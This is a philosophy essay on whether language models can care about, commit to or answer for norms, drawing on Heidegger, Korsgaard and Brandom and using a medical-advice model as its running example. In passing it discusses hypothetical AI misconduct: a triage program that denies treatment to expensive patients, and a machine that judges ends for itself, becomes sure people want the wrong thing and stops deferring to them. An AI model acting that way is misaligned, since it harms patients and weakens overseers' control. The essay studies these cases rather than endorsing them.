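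Heidegger used "care" to mean the structure of such a life, not kindness or worry. Lemelin explains it as having three inseparable sides. A physician begins from a situation she did not choose, including a language, a body of medicine and a hospital's customs. She acts with a view to what she may become, such as a good doctor. She is also absorbed in the chart in front of her, mostly doing what doctors do. The potassium value stands out to her as a reason for concern because all three sides are present.

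On Haugeland's reading, the death that matters is the collapse of a way of living and of the sense that things made within it, not the death of the organism. A doctor who lost her faith in medicine could undergo this collapse while in excellent health. The stake is therefore quite different from the bacterium's, and showing that a machine has no metabolism would not show that it has no stake of this kind.

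Steven Crowell, in *Normativity and Phenomenology in Husserl and Heidegger* (2013), uses Heidegger to explain how a norm can matter to someone *as* a norm, and not merely shape her behaviour. He argues that people act for the sake of being something, such as a parent or a teacher. Being a teacher, unlike being a certain height, requires someone to keep trying, and trying makes sense only if she can fail. The standards of teaching therefore matter to her in a way they don't to someone who happens to make the same movements. She need not stop to endorse them, as the view that norms come from self-government requires, because she is already guided by them in trying to be a teacher.

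Crowell then considers what happens when the trying breaks down. In what Heidegger calls anxiety, a person's roles no longer seem to call for any action. A teacher, for example, discovers that her role alone could not bind her. If she takes it up again, she becomes answerable for treating its demands as her reasons, and others can ask her to justify them. This is an attractive account of how the norms of a role bind, but it fits the norms of logic less well, since nobody seems able to opt out of those.

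Harry Frankfurt gave a plainer account in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982). He wrote that to care about something is to identify with it, so that one stands to lose when it suffers and to benefit when it thrives. Wanting something, such as an ice cream, can last only a minute, but caring has to last longer because it consists partly in guiding what one does over time. Frankfurt also denied that people can always choose what they care about. For example, a mother may find that she cannot bring herself to give up her child, even if she thinks it would be best.

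For Frankfurt, a physician who cares about her patient can be vulnerable to what happens to the patient. If a drug she prescribed stops the patient's heart, she has lost something, even if nobody finds out. His account doesn't require her to care about truth itself, but caring about the patient gives her good reason to care whether the potassium result is accurate.

### Applying the view to a model that corrects itself

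Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who drew heavily on Haugeland, brought these ideas to machine learning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers excel at, including finding patterns in enormous amounts of data. Judgment is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world her representations are about, and who will hold those representations to account when they get it wrong. Smith thought the systems of the time could reckon but not judge, though he did not claim that no machine could ever judge.

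The medical example shows how hard it is to apply this distinction from outside. Suppose the report gives a potassium of 12, more than twice the normal level, for a patient who is sitting up and chatting. This is almost impossible, since a level that high usually stops the heart. A doctor exercising judgment would suspect the blood sample before treating the patient. But a language model can also recommend a repeat test, and may give the same grounds. It then distinguishes, at least in its output, between the number on the report and the potassium in the patient. Smith would need to say what the model lacks.

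On Haugeland's account, the model has nothing at risk. When it withdraws its first recommendation, it gives up only a draft. If several results in a row contradict its advice, it may even give up its whole approach to the patient, but it will treat the next patient as it would have before, because its parameters are fixed. The chemist who abandons her theory cannot get back the years she put into it and has to find another way to be a chemist. To risk something comparable, the model would need standards that it carried from case to case, that could turn out not to work, and whose failure would leave it with no way to continue.

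Lemelin argues that adding a part to the model would not supply what it lacks. He borrows the philosopher Matthew Boyle's distinction between additive and transformative theories of the human mind. On an additive theory, people and language models share the ability to process text, and people also care. On a transformative theory, caring changes what the ability is. Lemelin denies that a model and a human reader do the same thing by different means, as an aeroplane and a bird both fly. He thinks that without caring, no patient or drug is ever present to the model as something to get right, so what it does is not reading.

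Lemelin's argument depends on matching Haugeland's wholes to the three sides of care. Fixed rules correspond to the present, inherited common sense to the past, and the anticipation of a plot to the future. Since care unites past, present and future, he concludes that nobody can build understanding by adding one ability after another. But even if the three abilities belong together in human readers, something else might be able to produce them separately. By his own account, language models already manage all three kinds of task without caring.

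Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that what researchers have found inside language models makes it increasingly hard to hold that the models merely imitate patterns. They distinguish three levels of understanding that a model might reach. Lemelin would presumably classify this account as additive. But an account with levels at least allows researchers to discover that a model understands more or less than they expected, whereas on his view no finding about its abilities would matter.

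Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, tries to show that the absence of care makes a practical difference. In one of his cases, engineers set a triage program to reduce costs, and it does so by denying treatment to expensive patients. Shakeri accepts the usual diagnosis, that the engineers gave it the wrong objective, but thinks it incomplete because the program also has no standpoint from which to ask whether it should be minimising costs at all. A manager who runs a similar scheme may feel that something is deeply wrong, and her unease makes it possible for her to stop, though Shakeri concedes that people and institutions often carry on regardless.

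A program that only outputs a priority score cannot question its objective because it has no way to represent it, which is a simpler explanation than a lack of care. Language models do not have this limitation. If a hospital asked one to run the scheme, it could object that the scheme would deny treatment to the sickest people. Shakeri would have to reply that this is not real questioning because the model feels no conflict, but then the lack of care no longer explains a failure in what the system does. He also describes an AI system as minimising loss "as its entire being", which does not fit a released model, since it computes no loss when it answers.

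Shakeri calls his reading an interpretation, not a causal theory. In practice, he concludes, people should treat AI as equipment, and any morally weighty or irreversible decision should be made by someone who can suffer the consequences. That may be good advice for a hospital even if the philosophy is mistaken, because a harmed patient needs somebody to hold responsible.

### Whether a machine could be committed

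Haugeland's account of the chemist mostly describes how she behaves over time. She notices results that her standards rule out, refuses to ignore them, looks for the fault in several places, and gives up the standards if nothing else works. An engineer could try to build a system that does all of this. If commitment is only this pattern, the claim that machines cannot have it is a prediction about what engineers can build, and such predictions have often been wrong.

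Haugeland himself took this point seriously. In the 1979 essay he wrote that machines lack personality "at present". Two years later, in *Semantic engines*, he imagined a robot that acted on its opinions, defended them, and changed them in response to evidence, and said such behaviour would suggest the opinions really were its own. He also observed that if people are a kind of computer, as cognitive scientists then supposed, some computers already care.

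By 2006 Haugeland had become "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility. He told Pagondiotis that people can choose whether to follow the rules they receive, whereas a computer has to execute the program with the highest priority. But in the same interview he rejected a similar argument by John Searle, who had imagined himself carrying out a program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Haugeland replied that nobody expected the part that executes the rules to understand Chinese; the hope was that the whole system would. The same reply works against his own argument. A processor cannot refuse to multiply two numbers, and a neuron cannot refuse to fire, but it does not follow that the larger system cannot refuse anything. Haugeland anticipated the objection that human refusal is also just obedience to a higher-priority rule. He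 called this idea "absurd, and even vile", which is not a reason to think it false.

Some people who accept the rest of Haugeland's view draw the opposite conclusion about machines. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) uses Heidegger and Haugeland as guides to building models that are more responsive to limits and time, and ends with the hope that computers might one day give a damn.

A defender can still insist that the pattern is not enough, since a system could go through every step of the chemist's crisis without losing anything. This seems right if losing something means being worse off. But then the defender needs to explain what makes a system worse off, and Haugeland's description of scientific practice does not explain this. Neither does Frankfurt's account, because it explains caring in terms of being open to loss.

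### The person who cares about nothing

The view also has to account for people who do not care. A man might no longer care about anything, including his work, his friends and his own future. He might still believe that a certain drug is dangerous for anyone with high potassium, that his neighbour has high potassium, and that the drug is safe for his neighbour. His indifference does not change the fact that these beliefs cannot all be true.

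Someone who holds that norms need a caring subject can accept that other people can assess the man's beliefs by the norms of logic, just as they can assess a thermostat's reading, but deny that the norms bind him from within. This seems to understate the man's position. If a friend points out the contradiction, he can see that at least one of his beliefs must be false. He may shrug, but he still recognises the mistake, which a thermostat never does.

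Shakeri takes a case from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that suggests a similar separation. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain deliberate endlessly over small decisions, because no option matters to them more than another. Shakeri uses the case to argue that intelligence depends on things mattering. But these patients can apparently still weigh considerations, and their trouble is with stopping. So the case is better evidence that people need to care in order to act than that they need to care in order to recognise a reason.

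Haugeland's best reply would be that a man who cared about nothing at all would have no beliefs. If he felt no pressure to give up one of two contradictory claims, they would just be sentences running through his head, and he would not be taking either to be true. On this reply, the man who shrugs still cares a little, because he sees the contradiction as a mistake. The reply is plausible, but it reduces caring to something very slight, such as a tendency to treat a conflict between one's claims as a sign that one of them is wrong. A person can have that tendency without staking a career or an identity on anything. It is also much easier to imagine in a machine than the chemist's crisis, and the model that withdraws the drug already behaves as if it had the tendency.

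## The view that norms come from self-government

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard traces the authority of norms to a person's ability to stop and ask whether to act on an impulse. Even someone who cares about very little can do this. In *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992, she developed Kant's idea that free people follow laws they give themselves. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she added that people make themselves into agents by acting on such laws. Philosophers call this strategy constitutivism, because it derives norms from what it is to be an agent.

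### From reflection to obligation

Korsgaard's argument has four main steps:

1. A reflective being can notice her own impulses. Once she does, an impulse no longer moves her automatically, and she has to decide whether it is a reason.
2. Deciding takes a principle. If she approved of one impulse only because a second impulse favoured it, she would have to ask the same question about the second.
3. Acting on principles makes her one agent. Without them there would be only a series of impulses, each causing a movement in turn, and nobody whose actions these were.
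4. She cannot avoid acting, because deciding to do nothing is also an action. She is therefore committed to the norms of being an agent, whatever else she wants.

Suppose a physician feels inclined to prescribe her usual drug for high blood pressure. Korsgaard thinks an animal would just act on its inclination, because "its desires are its will". The physician can ask whether her inclination is a reason. The drug works for most patients, which counts in its favour. But if her principle were to prescribe whatever works for most patients, she would have to ignore any result that made this patient different, so she rejects that principle. She can question a belief in the same way, by asking whether a number on a screen is a reason to think that the patient's potassium is high.

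Following Kant, Korsgaard tests a principle by asking whether one could will it as a law. She takes an example from Plato. A man may keep his own weapon because he wants it. He may also refuse to return a friend's weapon because the friend has gone mad and might hurt someone. But he may not refuse to return it merely because he wants it for himself. The third case has the same purpose as the first and the same action as the second. Since neither is wrong by itself, Korsgaard locates the fault in how the man combines them.

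People do not always follow their reflection. If the physician is tired enough, she may prescribe the drug anyway. Korsgaard therefore distinguishes power from authority, as the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler did. Reflection often lacks the power to control what people do, but they still think they ought to have followed it, and they punish themselves with guilt and regret. On her account, a norm binds from within because the part of a person that acts accepts that the part that thinks has a right to govern.

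However, a ruler who makes the laws can usually repeal them. If the physician could change her principle whenever it became inconvenient, anything she did would be right by her own law, and she would be no better off than Wittgenstein's diarist. Korsgaard uses the diary argument herself, and reads it as showing that a meaning or a reason requires two parties, one to lay down a law and one who can disobey it. For her, the thinking self and the acting self can be those parties. This allows for disobedience, but it does not explain how the lawgiver could be mistaken. A defender can add that the physician needs a reason to change her principle, and that convenience would not pass the test, but how much this helps depends on how demanding the test is.

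Korsgaard concedes that her argument so far leaves the content of the law open. An egoist acts on a principle too, and so does someone who treats every passing desire as a reason. She tries to close the gap by arguing that people find things important because those things are important to *them*, and that they must therefore value their own humanity as the source of that importance. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, objects that definite norms cannot follow from agency alone, and that Kantian views of this kind are too individualistic to explain the social side of morality. The medical case may need less than Korsgaard's full argument, because a physician who has set out to treat a patient already has to consider whether the treatment would kill the patient.

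### What an agent can lose

On this view, a person's practical identity is at stake. Korsgaard defines this as a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Being a psychiatrist can be such an identity, and it rules out revealing what patients say in confidence. Korsgaard writes that someone who violates an identity that is fundamental to her is "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead".

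This loss differs from both biological death and discomfort. Korsgaard describes a knight who believes he will be dishonoured unless he fights a duel. He is willing to risk his life because he takes his reputation to be who he is. Conversely, a doctor who conceals a fatal error may keep her health, salary and colleagues' trust but no longer be able to think of herself as a doctor.

She could also lose her unity as an agent, which is more basic. A doctor who gives up medicine can become a teacher, but she could not be a doctor or a teacher if her decisions in the morning never influenced what she did in the afternoon.

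In *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*, Berdini (2017) examines disorders of agency and finds evidence that people who have them still genuinely act. She concludes that Korsgaard's norms seem neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Korsgaard can reply that unity comes in degrees, so a poorly unified agent is still an agent, just as a house with a leaking roof gives poor shelter but is still a house.

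A system without feelings could apparently lose its unity. A hospital committee that adopts a policy on Monday and ignores it on Tuesday fails to act as one body, although a committee as such feels nothing. Practical identity is harder to separate from feeling, because it has to be a description under which its owner *values* herself. If guilt is only the way people register that they have broken their own law, a system might register the breach differently. But if the capacity to suffer over such a breach is part of valuing anything, a system without feelings has no practical identity to lose. The four steps do not settle which is true, though Korsgaard elsewhere connects having a good of one's own with being able to feel.

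The medical model has some unity within a conversation, since withdrawing its recommendation of the drug affects the rest of its advice. But if it recommends the drug to one patient and refuses it to another with the same results because they phrased their questions differently, no decision of the model's own connects the two answers.

Korsgaard grants that human choice, seen from outside, may look like a contest in which the strongest desire wins, though it does not look that way to the person choosing. The claim that the model only calculates probable tokens also describes it from outside, so it cannot show that the model is unable to deliberate or has no point of view of its own. But her argument gives an observer no way to find out whether the model has a point of view.

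### Whether one can decline to be an agent

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) argues against inferring what agents ought to do from what they are. The rules of chess bind only people who have some reason to play. Someone bored by chess may move the pieces as he likes, and will not care if told that this isn't really chess. Enoch imagines a "shmagent" with the same attitude to agency, who does something very like acting but without the aim that constitutivists think all action has. If they tell him he is not an agent, he answers that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". Enoch argues that the norms of agency do not bind him unless he has a reason to be an agent, and that those norms cannot supply this reason.

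Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Agency includes everything people do for reasons, even taking up chess and giving it up. People also cannot suspend their agency to evaluate it. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether the game is worth her time, but someone who asks whether to be an agent is already looking for reasons, as agents do. Even a person considering suicide uses the standards of agency to decide whether to remain an agent. Ferrero draws here on the philosopher David Velleman.

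In Enoch's second version of the objection, the shmagent cannot leave the game but plays it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero points out that people can pretend to play chess, but that pretending is itself something they do on purpose, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

The view may still seem circular, since an agent has to use the standards of agency to decide whether to be an agent. Following Velleman, Ferrero distinguishes what makes an answer correct from what the answer is. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal even if nobody has any reason to play. Similarly, the standards of agency can determine what counts as a good reason even if, by those standards, someone should stop being an agent. Ferrero accepts that he has not ruled out such a case.

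The reply works against anyone who tries to argue their way out of agency, but it is less successful at explaining why the norms deserve to be followed. Most people can't help seeing the two lines in a well-known optical illusion as unequal, but that does not make them unequal. Ferrero himself says his strategy disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting them.

Some defenders therefore look for a different foundation. Silverstein (2015) argues in *The Shmagency Question* that both sides are wrong about where the norms get their authority. Paakkunainen (2018) argues in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This is plausible for particular roles. A mother has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had any reason to become a mother. But a critic could say that these reasons come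 from the child's hunger, not from the nature of motherhood.

Ferrero allows that something entirely indifferent to agency might produce the shmagent's speech, but he compares it to a parrot that has learned the words, and he sees no reason to expect such a thing to resemble agents systematically. Language models provide a reason, because training adjusts them to match text that agents wrote. A model could therefore resemble an agent reliably whether or not it was one. This does not damage Ferrero's defence, because something that only repeats words, as a parrot does, is not challenging an argument. But it means that the inescapability of agency cannot be used to classify the medical model. If the model is an agent, the norms of agency bind it, but its fluent talk of reasons is to be expected whether or not it is one.

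### A test for commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a behavioural test for whether a system is committed to a norm. He argues that it is committed if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the corresponding goal. He relies on behaviour because he doubts that researchers will soon be able to identify beliefs and desires inside AI systems.

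He starts from constraints, which are facts about a system that make a task harder for it, such as hunger in a person or limited memory in a program. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy available to a system with those constraints would do better. For a goal $g$, an environment $e$ and constraints $C$, one can write this strategy as

$$s^*(C)=\underset{s\in S(C)}{\arg\max}\;V(s;\,g,e)$$

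where $S(C)$ is the set of available strategies and $V$ measures how well a strategy achieves the goal. A system has the meta-reflective capacity if, when its constraints change from $C$ to $C'$, it switches to $s^*(C')$. For example, a chess program might use the best rule of thumb for a machine that looks five moves ahead. If its owner makes it powerful enough to look fifty moves ahead, and it keeps the old rule although a better one is now available, it fails.

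Few systems would pass for every possible change, so Fleig-Goldstein measures the strength of a commitment by which conditions would defeat it. Suppose one vegan will eat meat only if she is starving, while another will eat it if she is starving or would otherwise offend her host. The first has the stronger commitment, because everything that defeats hers also defeats the other's, but not the reverse. His measure does not rank two people who give way under entirely different pressures.

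He also separates weakness from the belief that a norm has exceptions. In his example, two starving vegans eat meat on a desert island, but only one thinks it is wrong. He predicts that with more willpower, the one who thinks it wrong might stop, while the other would carry on.

The easiest way to change the constraints on a language model is to change the text it receives. When users told OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often apologise and agree. GPT-4, released in 2023, kept answering 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as evidence of a real but limited commitment to rational norms. He contrasts it with image generators that were asked for a room without an elephant, drew one, apologised, and then drew another. These systems are now old, so the examples are more useful for explaining the test than for assessing current models.

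To pass in the medical case, a model would have to keep rejecting the drug when the patient insists that her potassium is fine, or when the result is buried in the middle of 300 pages of records. It would also have to improve when the task became easier, for instance by using a second blood test if one arrived. If someone pointed out a mistake, the model would have to stop making it, not just apologise. Before holding a model responsible, people would have to decide which failures to excuse. Fleig-Goldstein compares a driver who misses a speed-limit sign because another car is overtaking dangerously with one who misses it because he is drunk.

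These are useful tests, but the capacity involves less reflection than its name suggests. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to making toast if it fetched its own bread, ordered more when the bread ran out, and still worked when someone unplugged it. Such a toaster adapts its methods to its goal but does not reflect on whether to make toast. He also says a system that recycled only to deceive people about its character would have a limited commitment to recycling.

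In Korsgaard's terms, Fleig-Goldstein is measuring how much power a goal has over what a system does, but she wanted to explain the goal's authority. Either can exist without the other. The toaster's goal has great power, but the toaster does not recognise it as having any authority. A man who gives up drinking every Monday and relapses every Tuesday may fully recognise the authority of his resolution, although it has almost no power over him. Fleig-Goldstein would say that the man has at most a flimsy aspiration, which seems too harsh, because he knows each time that he has failed. The capacity is therefore not sufficient for a norm to bind from within, and it may not be necessary either.

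### Choosing one's own ends

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines that can do what the toaster cannot. They start from the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises the standard way of building AI agents, in which engineers specify an objective and the machine optimises for it. Russell objects that people are bad at specifying what they want, like King Midas when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He proposes a machine that tries to find out what people want and remains uncertain about it, which gives it an incentive to ask them and to let them switch it off.

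Wright and Sparks welcome this, but point out that people sometimes want bad things. They argue that a machine should respond to reasons for adopting an end, and that one that pursued pointless ends efficiently would not really be intelligent. Suppose a man asks for help lowering his blood pressure as far as possible before an insurance examination. A machine of the standard kind would do that. Russell's machine would work out that he wants cheaper insurance and help him get it. Wright and Sparks's machine would also consider whether cheaper insurance is worth the risk of his collapsing.

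Wright and Sparks do not claim that machines have the freedom Kant thought self-government requires, and they allow that machines may never have it. Their proposal also carries a risk, because a machine that judged ends for itself could become sure that people wanted the wrong thing. It would then have less reason to defer to them than Russell's machine, which defers because it is unsure what people want. Wright and Sparks expect their approach to explain what kind of uncertainty a machine needs, but a machine that is uncertain about what is good will not necessarily ask people.

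Nobody chooses her first ends, so the fact that a machine got its first ends from training does not by itself show that it cannot choose its ends. Korsgaard holds that different social worlds give people different identities, and Ferrero notes that children become agents gradually, through browbeating and manipulation as well as argument. Fleig-Goldstein compares a model's initial training to a person's evolution and childhood. A physician whose parents pushed her into medicine can still govern herself if she can ask whether to remain a doctor and act on the answer.

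Training prevents self-government only if it leaves a system with no means of questioning its ends. The chess program has no such means, but a language model learns from text that contains arguments against almost every human aim, including obedience and helpfulness. Later training could teach it never to use those arguments. Some parents try to do the same to their children, and most people would say this damages the children's autonomy too.

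A child, unlike a neural network, has desires before anyone teaches her anything, and these give her a basis for opposing her parents' plans. The network starts from random numbers, so it can oppose one part of its training only by drawing on another part.

On Korsgaard's account, it matters more that a person's decisions last. If the physician decides to leave medicine, her decision affects what she does next year. A released model might conclude during a conversation that it has been too eager to please and change its advice to that patient, but the change ends with the conversation. To give itself a law, the model would need its decisions to persist, perhaps through notes carried from one conversation to the next.

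## The view that norms come from holding one another to account

Korsgaard places the lawgiver and the one who can disobey inside a single person, whereas the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom assign these roles to different people. If a physician tells a colleague that a patient's potassium is normal, the colleague can ask how she knows, remember what she said, and hold her to what follows from it. The physician cannot get out of her claim by deciding she meant something else. On this view, people answer to reasons because they belong to communities whose members treat one another as answerable.

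### Learning rules before being able to follow them

Sellars gave the view its best-known phrase in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). To say that someone knows something, he argued, is to place her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say and ask others to do the same. A thermometer and a nurse may both respond reliably to a fever, but the nurse's statement "he has a fever" implies that the patient's temperature is not normal, and a doctor can ask her what evidence she has. *If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta, 2023) quotes Sellars as writing that words describe things, "rather than merely label" them, only because they locate those things in "a space of implications".

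This makes it puzzling how anyone enters the space of reasons. If a child had to obey the rules of language to learn it, she would first have to understand the rules, which would already require a language. Sambrotta finds a related regress in Wittgenstein. If acting correctly always meant consulting a rule, consulting that rule correctly would require another rule.

Sellars's solution was a kind of behaviour he called pattern-governed, which falls between merely conforming to a rule and following it. One of his examples is the dance a bee uses to direct other bees to food. No bee intends the pattern, but it isn't accidental either. Bees make these movements because earlier bees succeeded with dances of the same shape.

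Training shapes a child's speech much as natural selection shapes an animal's behaviour. A toddler points at a cat and says "dog". Her father says "No, that's a cat", and smiles when she repeats it. He knows the rule and acts on it, while she only picks up a tendency to say "cat" when there is a cat. Sellars explained this by distinguishing rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock can't obey the rule that clocks ought to chime on the quarter-hour, but its owner can act on that rule by keeping the clock in order. Likewise, children ought to call cats "cats", and at first only the people bringing them up can act on that rule. Later the child corrects her little brother, and then herself, and by then she is following the rule.

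Trained models seem to have reached at least this middle stage. Suppose a rater who knows the medical rule marks down an answer that recommends a drug despite a dangerous potassium result, and training then makes such answers less likely. When the finished model withdraws its draft, the rule is part of the explanation, because the rater acted on it. Nobody corrects the network in the first stage of training, but most of the people who wrote its training text were following rules as they wrote. So the model doesn't conform merely by chance. It is in a similar position to Boghossian's programmed email-answerer, who conformed to a rule that only somebody else accepted. If Sellars is right, every speaker started out in much the same position, so being in it now doesn't show that a system has to stay there.

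It is harder to say what would show that a system had moved on. Some models now act as trainers themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) point to a training method in which models evaluate one another's outputs without any people present. A model that marks down an answer for ignoring the potassium result outwardly does what the father did. Its marking could still be one more pattern that training produced, but the same could be true of a three-year-old who tells off her teddy bear for saying "dog". Sellars does not specify when playing at correction becomes real correction.

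### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom described the practice that the child joins. He argued that to assert something is to undertake a commitment. The speaker lets other people rely on her claim and takes on the job of defending it if someone challenges it. An entitlement is the right to make the claim, and people often commit themselves to claims without having it. Brandom calls keeping track of commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

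A speaker's commitments depend on inference. Brandom (2025), in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, describes the content of a sentence as its role as a premise and as a conclusion. Understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out, all of which vary with what else one accepts. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, borrows Brandom's example that "it's red" implies that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry is not. Speakers can therefore have commitments they haven't noticed. Someone who says that a berry is a blackberry, and then that it is red, is committed to its being unripe.

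Suppose Ana and Ben are out to dinner, and Ana says, "The last train leaves at eleven." Ben says it is Sunday, and that Sunday trains stop at ten. Ana replies that she looked at the Sunday timetable this morning, and hands him her phone. He notices that the timetable is last year's and tells her. "Then I was wrong," she says. "We'd better go." Each of them keeps a record of where Ana stands:

| What happens | Ben's record of Ana | Ana's record of herself |
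|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her claim | Committed and entitled | Committed and entitled |
| Ben says that Sunday trains stop at ten | Committed, but owes an answer | Committed, but owes an answer |
| Ana cites the Sunday timetable | Committed and entitled again | Committed and entitled again |
| Ben notices that the timetable is old | Committed but not entitled | Committed and entitled, until he tells her |
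| Ana withdraws her claim | No longer committed | No longer committed |

Each person keeps their own score, and nobody keeps an official one. When Ben notices the date, he treats Ana as mistaken, though her claim still seems right to her. Their two records can together mark the distinction between seeming right and being right, which Wittgenstein's diarist could not draw alone. But Ben could be the one who is wrong, perhaps because the old timetable still applies, so Brandom does not let any one person's record, or the whole community's, settle what is correct. Ana's claim is about the train, and anyone keeping score can ask whether the others are right about it.

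This lets Brandom explain the error on the ward where everyone trusts a badly calibrated machine. The staff agree, but their claims are about potassium, and someone with a better machine can later find that they were all mistaken. Critics doubt that an account built on social practice can support this answer. Arai and Tsugawa report the complaint that it "loses the world", and note that Brandom has since added that the world has a conceptual structure of its own, whatever people think. The addition helps explain the staff's error, but it also means that a norm's authority comes partly from the facts, and not only from people holding one another to account.

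A physician can keep the same kind of record for the medical model. The model's draft says that the drug is suitable, but the laboratory report shows high potassium, which the drug would raise further. She records that the model is committed to its claim but not entitled to it. The model then withdraws the drug and states that the patient's potassium is too high. Suppose the draft had also recommended a salt substitute. Many of these contain potassium chloride, so the new claim counts against that recommendation too, whether or not the model mentions it. If the model leaves the salt substitute in, the physician can object that it has changed a sentence without accepting what follows from the new claim.

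When the laboratory calls about the burst blood cells, the model is no longer entitled to say that the patient's potassium is high. It should recommend another blood test, because the call doesn't entitle it to say that her potassium is normal or to restart the drug. The physician can write all this down, but that leaves open whether the model undertook any commitments or the physician is only writing as if it had.

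### What a speaker has to lose

The stake here is standing, which includes the right to have one's word taken. It cannot be enough that other people record the loss of standing. If staff on a hospital ward find that a thermometer gives false readings, they stop relying on it. This records a loss of trust, but the thermometer never made a claim that it could withdraw.

In his 2023 paper, Sambrotta requires much more. He starts from scientific editors who refuse to list ChatGPT as an author because it cannot take responsibility, although they seem to accept that it can contribute to the science. He replies that taking responsibility for what one says is part of understanding it. People teach one another this responsibility through praise and blame. Sambrotta thinks they cannot teach it to present machines, which cannot suffer or enjoy anything and so cannot appreciate a punishment as a punishment.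 He allows that future systems might differ.

However, Sambrotta also says that the purpose of sanctions is to get people to adjust their behaviour. A low rating in training adjusts a model's behaviour without hurting it. Brandom's own examples of sanctions do not all involve pain either. He imagines a community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a certain kind of leaf. Its members might beat an offender with sticks, but they might instead bar him from a festival, which takes away his right to attend even if he hates festivals.

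A surgeon might not care what her colleagues think and feel nothing when they catch her in a mistaken claim, yet still recognise that she owes them a correction, make it, and stop relying on the claim. She seems to be a full participant in the practice. Unlike the thermometer, she keeps a record of her own commitments and changes it in response to challenges. This suggests that participating requires a speaker to be able to keep track of a loss of standing, but not to mind it.

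A practice made up only of such people might not last, because nothing would discourage them from asserting whatever was convenient. The practice may therefore need some participants who care about trust, without needing every participant to care. If so, a machine that cared about nothing could perhaps join a practice sustained by people who do.

### Whether a language model asserts anything

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that outputs "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that it has not, and Sambrotta (2026) sets out and endorses that argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. On this argument, when we correct a child, we treat her as having made a commitment that she has to answer for. Training a model only adjusts it towards likely sequences of words, even when the training uses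 human feedback. The model gives answers that match good inferences without responding to the norms of inference. Treating that match as enough is what Brandom calls regularism, the mistake of reducing what is correct to what regularly happens.

The contrast with the child is too sharp. The toddler's father treats her as someone who will be able to make claims later, not as someone who has already made a claim about the cat and owes him a retraction. The argument also moves from what training measures to what the finished model responds to. But a network that tracked which claims follow from which could be better at predicting people's words, because people often say things that follow from what they have just said. A better reason for denying that models assert is that parents correct a child so that she can join other speakers, whereas companies usually correct a model to get better answers.

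If the models do not assert, we need another account of what they do when they give reasons and take claims back. They might speak on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does. The article rejects this because in an ordinary chat no identifiable person stands behind the words. That seems right for a general chatbot, but if a hospital offers the medical model under its own name, the patient can hold the hospital to the advice. Other philosophers compare models to young children who are just beginning to assert. The article replies that models respond to a different kind of norm, about which words occur together, rather than partly grasping the norms of inference. But this reply seems to apply to Sellars's toddler too, who at first only repeats what earns a smile.

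The article calls model outputs simulations of assertion, which users treat as real in a kind of make-believe. Sambrotta suggests the term "degenerate speech acts" for utterances that have the form of an assertion when nobody has undertaken the commitment. The term is convenient, but it assumes that models cannot undertake commitments.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on what models can or cannot do. He treats standing as a position that people confer, and argues that only the human has it in a conversation with a model. Only people enforce what counts as correct and answer for the consequences. An output has standing only if someone takes it up, so an answer that nobody reads has none. Human feedback turns some people's assessments into a training signal, but it does not make the model a scorekeeper. Fenoglio says that no behaviour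 could show otherwise, however capable models become, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give them a position.

If standing were only something that people confer, it would be hard to explain how they could be wrong to withhold it. Before the American Civil War, courts in the southern states generally did not let enslaved people testify against white people. An enslaved woman who had seen a white person commit a crime still had good reason to believe what she did, and the court was wrong to exclude her. Fenoglio could rightly say that she had standing among the other people who held her to account, but the court's mistake was to ignore someone who could see, remember and answer questions as well as any other witness. If a person's abilities can make it wrong to deny her standing, then abilities bear on who should have it, and evidence about what models can do becomes relevant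 again.

Arai and Tsugawa are more favourable to models. They propose Brandom's theory as an account of what words mean in a language model. A model learns from how people use words to infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple", without needing a general premise about apples. They treat a low rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, so that the model and its raters together determine which of its sentences are correct. They call this a consensus theory of truth, but leave open whether models use concepts as rational beings do.

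One of their own examples shows the weakness of this proposal. They point out that if someone changed every "apples are red" in the training text to "apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably say the same. If raters then rewarded it for saying so, a consensus theory would count the claim as correct. It would also count a confident answer that ignored the patient's potassium as correct, if raters liked it. Ana and Ben, by contrast, can find each other mistaken about the train. A rating is also a poor challenge, because it does not explain what was wrong with an answer or let the model defend it. An objection during a conversation can do both, so conversation is a better place than training to look for scorekeeping.

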